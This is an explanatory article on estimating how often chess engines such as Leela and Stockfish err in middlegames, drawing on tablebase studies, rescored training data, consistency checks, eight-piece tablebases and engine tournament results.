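Yes, but nobody knows how often they occur. Tournament results prove that top engines still make mistakes with at least seven pieces on the board, and consistency checks have found wrong evaluations in ordinary middlegames. Neither gives an error rate that can be compared with the tablebase counts.

In their talk, Haque and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero-style programs are clearly not close to perfect play. Most of their evidence comes from endgames. Extending the conclusion to a board with 25 pieces requires an assumption about how the error rate changes as pieces are added, and there are reasons to expect either a rise or a fall.

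### More pieces could mean more mistakes, or fewer

Leela's error rate rose from four pieces to five in both tablebase studies, although the choice of endings explains some of the increase. Winning plans also get longer as pieces are added. According to *Eight-piece tablebases*, an article on Chess.com, the longest forced win takes 243 moves with six pieces and 517 with seven. If the length kept doubling, the record with eight pieces would be about a thousand moves, though early results from the tablebase builder Marc Bourzutschky suggest that the pattern may not hold. These records come from exceptional positions, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical win takes.

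A middlegame position is also almost certain to be new to the network. In Connect Four, networks made larger errors in rarer positions. But a new middlegame position usually resembles thousands that the network has trained on, whereas an endgame with a bishop and knight against a pawn may be an unfamiliar kind of position.

Training favours the middlegame in other ways too. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-d0b74ce1e5eb.nnue* records that Stockfish's developers once gave a training position with *i* pieces a relative weight of

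$$1 + \frac{i\,(32-i)}{256}$$

A position with 16 pieces gets a weight of 2, modestly more than the 1.44 for a position with four. The games probably matter more than this difference, since most of their moves are played long before only four pieces are left.

The number of safe moves also affects how often an engine errs. In a quiet, drawn middlegame, a dozen moves may keep the draw. Suppose an engine is 1,000 times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular mistake. The formula that Anderson and colleagues fitted to human players then gives an error rate of 0.15% in positions where 60% of the legal moves are mistakes, but only 0.011% where 10% are. An engine could therefore make far fewer mistakes in middlegames than in endgames even if it were no better at telling safe moves from mistakes there.

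Middlegame positions are dangerous when they have only one good move, and Stockfish's network was trained on fewer of these than its games contain. *Dev Builds » 20230209-0650* (Xu, 2023) describes removing positions "likely having only one good move" from most of the training data. The filter ran a six-ply search for the two best moves and dropped the position if their scores were too far apart. This makes sense for a network that only has to evaluate quiet positions while the search handles the tactics. It also means that positions with one good move would be the hardest for the network in a test without search.

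### Training data corrected with tablebases

Developers can use tablebases to correct an engine's training data, but only for positions that tablebases cover. An engine trained on the corrected data may play small endgames unusually well for reasons that don't apply to the rest of chess.

Leela's developers correct training data with a program called the rescorer. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) explains that the rescorer is mainly used to look up positions from self-play games in the tables, set the correct result and number of remaining moves, and pass this information back to earlier positions. David Chanin, in a tutorial on training Leela networks, writes that all of Leela's best networks use rescored data. Leela Chess Zero published its description of the rescorer a week before the cutoff date for the strong network that Haque and colleagues tested, so that network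 was very probably trained on corrected data, though neither source mentions it by name.

For example, suppose White reaches a won ending with queen against rook in a self-play game, then makes a mistake and draws. Without correction, training would label every position in the game as a draw. The rescorer relabels the positions before the mistake as wins, including the earlier ones with more pieces.

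Passing the result back corrects only the mistakes made after the game entered the tables. If White had a won position with 20 pieces but made a mistake that gave up the win before reaching a drawn seven-piece ending, the 20-piece position is still labeled a draw. Rescoring therefore makes middlegame labels more accurate, but not exact.

In the four-piece positions where Leela's search preferred a drawing move, the network had given values as low as 0.11 to positions that were certain wins. If rescoring corrected the training data, failed wins in self-play can't explain these values, so the network must have had trouble distinguishing difficult wins from similar-looking draws. The corrections that Leela Chess Zero lists apply to the result and the number of remaining moves, not to the policy, which learns from earlier searches. Most of the mistakes in the tablebase tests came from the policy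 alone.

Stockfish's data have a similar history. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data. That November, VandeVondele's *Dev Builds » 20211129-1156* reported that the training set included games from Leela's T60 run that Michael Babigian had rescored with seven-piece tablebases. A month later, VandeVondele's *Dev Builds » 20211222-1002* listed more of Babigian's files in a 99 GB mixture.

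The version Sadmine and colleagues tested, 15.1, came out a year after that. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* describes an intermediate network from July 2022, trained on the previous best mixture of Leela and Stockfish data plus games of Fischer random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled positions. Stockfish's announcement of version 15.1 mentions the same addition. So version 15.1 was probably also trained on some corrected endgames, though no source gives a complete list of its training files. Two months after version 15.1 was released, Xu used Leela data from several runs, some of it rescored with 16 TB of seven-piece tables, most of the full set.

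Small endgames have the best labels in both engines' training data but probably make up only a small part of it. The better labels would make tablebase error rates underestimate how often the engines err in the rest of chess, while the rarity would make them overestimate it. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects. One could train two identical networks, one on corrected data and the other on uncorrected, and count the mistakes each makes.

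For version 19, the Stockfish project reports rescoring hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong Leela network. Unlike tablebase results, these scores are available for positions with any number of pieces, but they are only estimates. If Leela's network misjudges a type of position, Stockfish's may now learn the same mistake. Agreement between the two engines is therefore weaker evidence that an evaluation is correct than it was when they were trained separately.

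### Contradictions in middlegame evaluations

The most direct evidence about middlegames comes from Fluri and colleagues, who looked for positions where Leela's evaluations contradicted each other. They took 400,000 positions from master games, all after move 15 and with at least ten pieces on the board, more than five of which were neither kings nor pawns. Leela 0.29 evaluated each position with 400 simulations, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

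They ran four checks:

- **Recommended move:** play the move Leela prefers and evaluate the new position. After the change of sign for the other player, the evaluation should stay about the same.
- **Forced move:** do the same where only one move is legal.
- **Mirroring:** swap the two sides' positions and the player to move.
- **Board transformation:** rotate or reflect a position without pawns or castling. Such positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them, with eight pieces each.

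The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than a given amount.

| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Board transformation | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

So after Leela's own recommended move, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in about 120 of the 400,000 positions. If *a* and *b* are two estimates of the same exact value *v*, then

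$$|a-b| \le |a-v| + |b-v|$$

A gap of more than 0.5 therefore means that at least one of the estimates is off by more than 0.25.

A change in Leela's evaluation is not always a fault. The evaluation is a forecast, and 0.5 can be a sensible forecast for a position that turns out to be a win. After the recommended move is played, the new search looks further along that line, so the forecast may change for good reason. Mirroring a position adds no new information, so a change there is harder to justify. Large changes were rarest for mirrored positions.

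A contradiction also doesn't prove that the engine chose a wrong move. When only one move is legal, the engine has no choice to make, yet the evaluation still changed by more than 0.5 in 0.01% of such cases. Leela might greatly overrate its preferred move and still be right to play it if every other move is worse.

In at least one position from a master game, the evaluation error led to a bad move. Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could checkmate. If another move would have avoided the loss, this was also a mistake by the tablebase definition.

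An engine can also be consistent but wrong. In the rook-against-pawn position where Kc3 only draws, Leela's average value for Kc3 stayed the highest for about 6,000 simulations. A check with 400 simulations before and after the move would probably have found two similar evaluations, both far too high. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model that passes such checks may still be unreliable.

More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. An eightfold increase in simulations, from 400 to 3,200, cut failures after the recommended move by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The first fourfold increase, to 1,600, reduced changes above 0.25 about threefold. In the tablebase test, the same increase reduced Leela's mistakes threefold in KQRkq but eightfold in the four-piece endings. Middlegames therefore look more like the harder ending, although contradictions and mistakes are different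 measures and the tests used different networks.

Random sampling also understates what a determined opponent could find. For the rotation check, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions that had produced the largest contradictions. With 1,600 simulations per position, changes above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of the positions tried by random search, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% in three runs of the genetic algorithm.

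Stockfish 15.1's evaluations were also inconsistent. When it searched 81,000 positions per move, enough to match Leela's strength, its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after 1.1% of its recommended moves. This rate can't be compared with Leela's 0.03%, because Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning long before it has found a forced mate, which exaggerates the changes. Comparing Stockfish's neural network with its older hand-written evaluation is safer. With enough extra search to play equally well, the older evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in only 0.2% of cases. When both searched 81,000 positions per move, the older evaluation was about as inconsistent as the neural network, or more so. The deeper search therefore seems to account for most of the difference, and two equally strong programs can differ fivefold in how often their evaluations change this much.

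The 0.03% figure can't yet be turned into an estimate of the middlegame error rate. Running the same checks on positions with seven pieces or fewer might make a rough estimate possible, because the tablebase would show what share of real mistakes come with a contradiction and how many contradictions involve no mistake.

### Eight-piece tablebases as a new test

In February 2026, the chess site Lichess announced exact results for a large group of eight-piece positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes the 63 TiB of tables, which Marc Bourzutschky generated and Niklas Fiekas helped put online.

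The partial eight-piece tablebases cover positions with at least one "opposing pair", a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file that block each other's path to promotion. A white pawn on g4 and a black pawn on g6 form such a pair. Neither can promote unless something is captured first, and a capture leads to an already solved seven-piece position. Other pawns may promote, but the pair stays, so the new position is still in the group. The builders can therefore skip most eight-piece endings. A complete set would need all the endings that promotions can lead to, including promotions to a rook, bishop or knight.

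The group has about 500 trillion positions, 1.3% of all those with eight pieces. But it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that people and engines reach in games, because the starting position has eight opposing pairs and at least one often survives. The tables omit very lopsided endings in which one side has only a pawn. Lichess doesn't expect full eight-piece tables any time soon. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have also solved some nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs.

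These tables could provide the best test yet of whether the errors continue beyond seven pieces. Nobody could have used them to correct the training data of an engine released before they existed. And since so many of the positions come up in play, a tester could use real games instead of a list of every possible arrangement:

1. Collect eight-piece positions with an opposing pair from engine games played before 2026.
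2. Look up the exact result before and after each move.
3. Count the mistakes, and compare the engine's recorded score with the exact result.

Lichess has searched a large collection of engine games to see how often such positions arise, so the games needed for the comparison exist, but no one appears to have published it. The examples in the announcement come from human games. In one, from 1976, Tigran Petrosian drew with Viktor Korchnoi from a position that the tables list as a win for White. Lichess calls the win "quite tricky even with the help of a chess engine", which suggests that engines may struggle with it too but doesn't measure their errors.

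The tables also confirm an older finding that a bishop move to h1 was Black's only way to draw in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. It took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. FinalGen, a 2012 program that computes exact results for a narrow class of endings, was the first computer tool able to resolve the position. The agreement supports the tables' accuracy, but it doesn't show how often Leela or Stockfish would choose the right move.

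This test will soon be weaker, because once developers rescore training games with the new tables, engines will have the same advantage in eight-piece positions that they now have in smaller ones. Opposing pairs may also make a position easier or harder than other eight-piece positions. The master-game positions that Fluri and colleagues used all have more than eight pieces.

### Mistakes that match results prove

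Some mistakes in larger positions can be proved without a tablebase. In top engine tournaments, two engines play each chosen opening twice, once with each colour. Let *v* be the exact value of the opening position for White. A perfect player scores at least *v* with White and at least −*v* with Black, so it scores at least zero in total, which is half the points from the pair. An engine that scores less than half has therefore made at least one mistake, even though nobody knows *v*.

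*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports on the final between Stockfish and Leela in the TCEC engine tournament. Stockfish won five of the first ten pairs, so Leela made at least five mistakes in those games. Leela won its first pair immediately afterwards and at least two more later, so Stockfish made mistakes too. (One of Stockfish's later wins doesn't count as evidence, because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position.)

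The newest final gives the same result for another engine. According to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Stockfish beat Reckless by 59 points to 41 in April 2026. An engine can lose a pair by at most two points, so the 18-point margin means Reckless lost at least nine pairs and made at least nine mistakes.

If TCEC still ends a game as soon as it reaches the six-piece tables, these mistakes happened with at least seven pieces on the board. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) shows that 34% of that season's games ended through tablebases. Another 44% ended under the tournament's draw rule, which might occasionally have stopped a game that one side could still win. The error in such a game could be in the engines' evaluations rather than in any particular move.

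The argument gives only a minimum for the number of errors, because two engines that make the same mistake in both games of a pair will split the points, and neither mistake will show in the score.

The engines' scores provide some further tentative evidence. In game 94 of the Season 27 final, Stockfish's score indicated a win while Leela's was close to zero, a gap that *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) calls quite rare in recent finals. In an earlier game, Stockfish's score showed a winning advantage for a while in a queen-against-rook ending that the defender could hold. The rarity of large gaps would be stronger evidence that the scores are accurate if the two engines' training data were unrelated.

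### What the draw rates add

The Season 28 final had 43 draws in 100 games, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often engines err, because the organizers choose openings that favour one side. They do this because, according to a contributor to *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* (2024), the strongest engines always draw from balanced openings when they have enough time.

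Tests with balanced openings are more informative. Stefan Pohl, who builds opening collections for engine tests, had Stockfish 16 play 1,000 games against another top engine, Torch 1, at three minutes a game plus one second a move. They drew 91.6% of the games. In *HERT book is drawish*, MMarco (2024) reports that Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% of its games from another set of balanced openings, while Stockfish 11 drew 71% against itself from the same set.

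If all those openings are theoretical draws, every decisive game contains at least one mistake. Decisive games fell from 29% with the older version to 6% with the newer one, so mistakes that the opponent could exploit became much rarer. Games in the Season 27 final averaged about 160 decisions, counting both players. At that length, a 6% rate of decisive games would mean that the engines make mistakes in at least 0.04% of decisions.

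The true error rate could be much higher, because two mistakes in a drawn game can cancel out. If the same engine or closely related engines play both sides, this could happen regularly without either engine's score moving far from zero.

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and consult engines, has even fewer decisive games. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments. The final of the 34th world correspondence championship began in December 2024, and by 23 August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Easy draws may finish first, so the remaining games could still include wins.

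These results support the idea that most positions in a well-played game allow several moves that hold the draw. They also make it unlikely that players often make mistakes that an opponent with a strong engine and several days could punish. But they can't rule out mistakes that every available engine overlooks, because almost all the players rely on similar programs.

### How far the lesson goes beyond chess

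Fluri and colleagues treat chess as a test case for evaluating other systems that may one day surpass people. They conclude that a system can perform strongly on average and still make rare, severe errors in single decisions, and that such errors are a major barrier to trusting a model when the stakes are high. They also ran consistency checks on language models from 2023. In 78 of 1,560 cases in one test, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a suspect but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Those models weren't superhuman at the task, so the argument about superhuman systems relies mostly on the chess results.

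Haque and colleagues end their talk by asking whether their results hold a lesson for medicine and the engineering of safety-critical systems, where people need strong guarantees of correctness. They also mention that opponents have tricked KataGo into losing by exploiting its failure to notice when a group of stones is being surrounded. An error that almost never arises in normal play can matter a great deal if someone is looking for it.

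The error rates of chess engines, which are low with search and higher without it, don't show how reliable a medical system that recommends treatments is. Chess has exact rules, so every position has a correct result, and an engine can try out thousands of continuations before choosing a move. Search removed nearly all of Leela's mistakes in small endgames. A medical system can't try each treatment on the patient first, and often nobody can say afterwards whether another choice would have been better.

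Lessons from the history of the training data may carry over to positions with no exact answer better than any error rate does. Developers can use exact answers to correct a system as well as to test it, so good results where those answers exist may be weak evidence of how the system performs in cases nobody can check.
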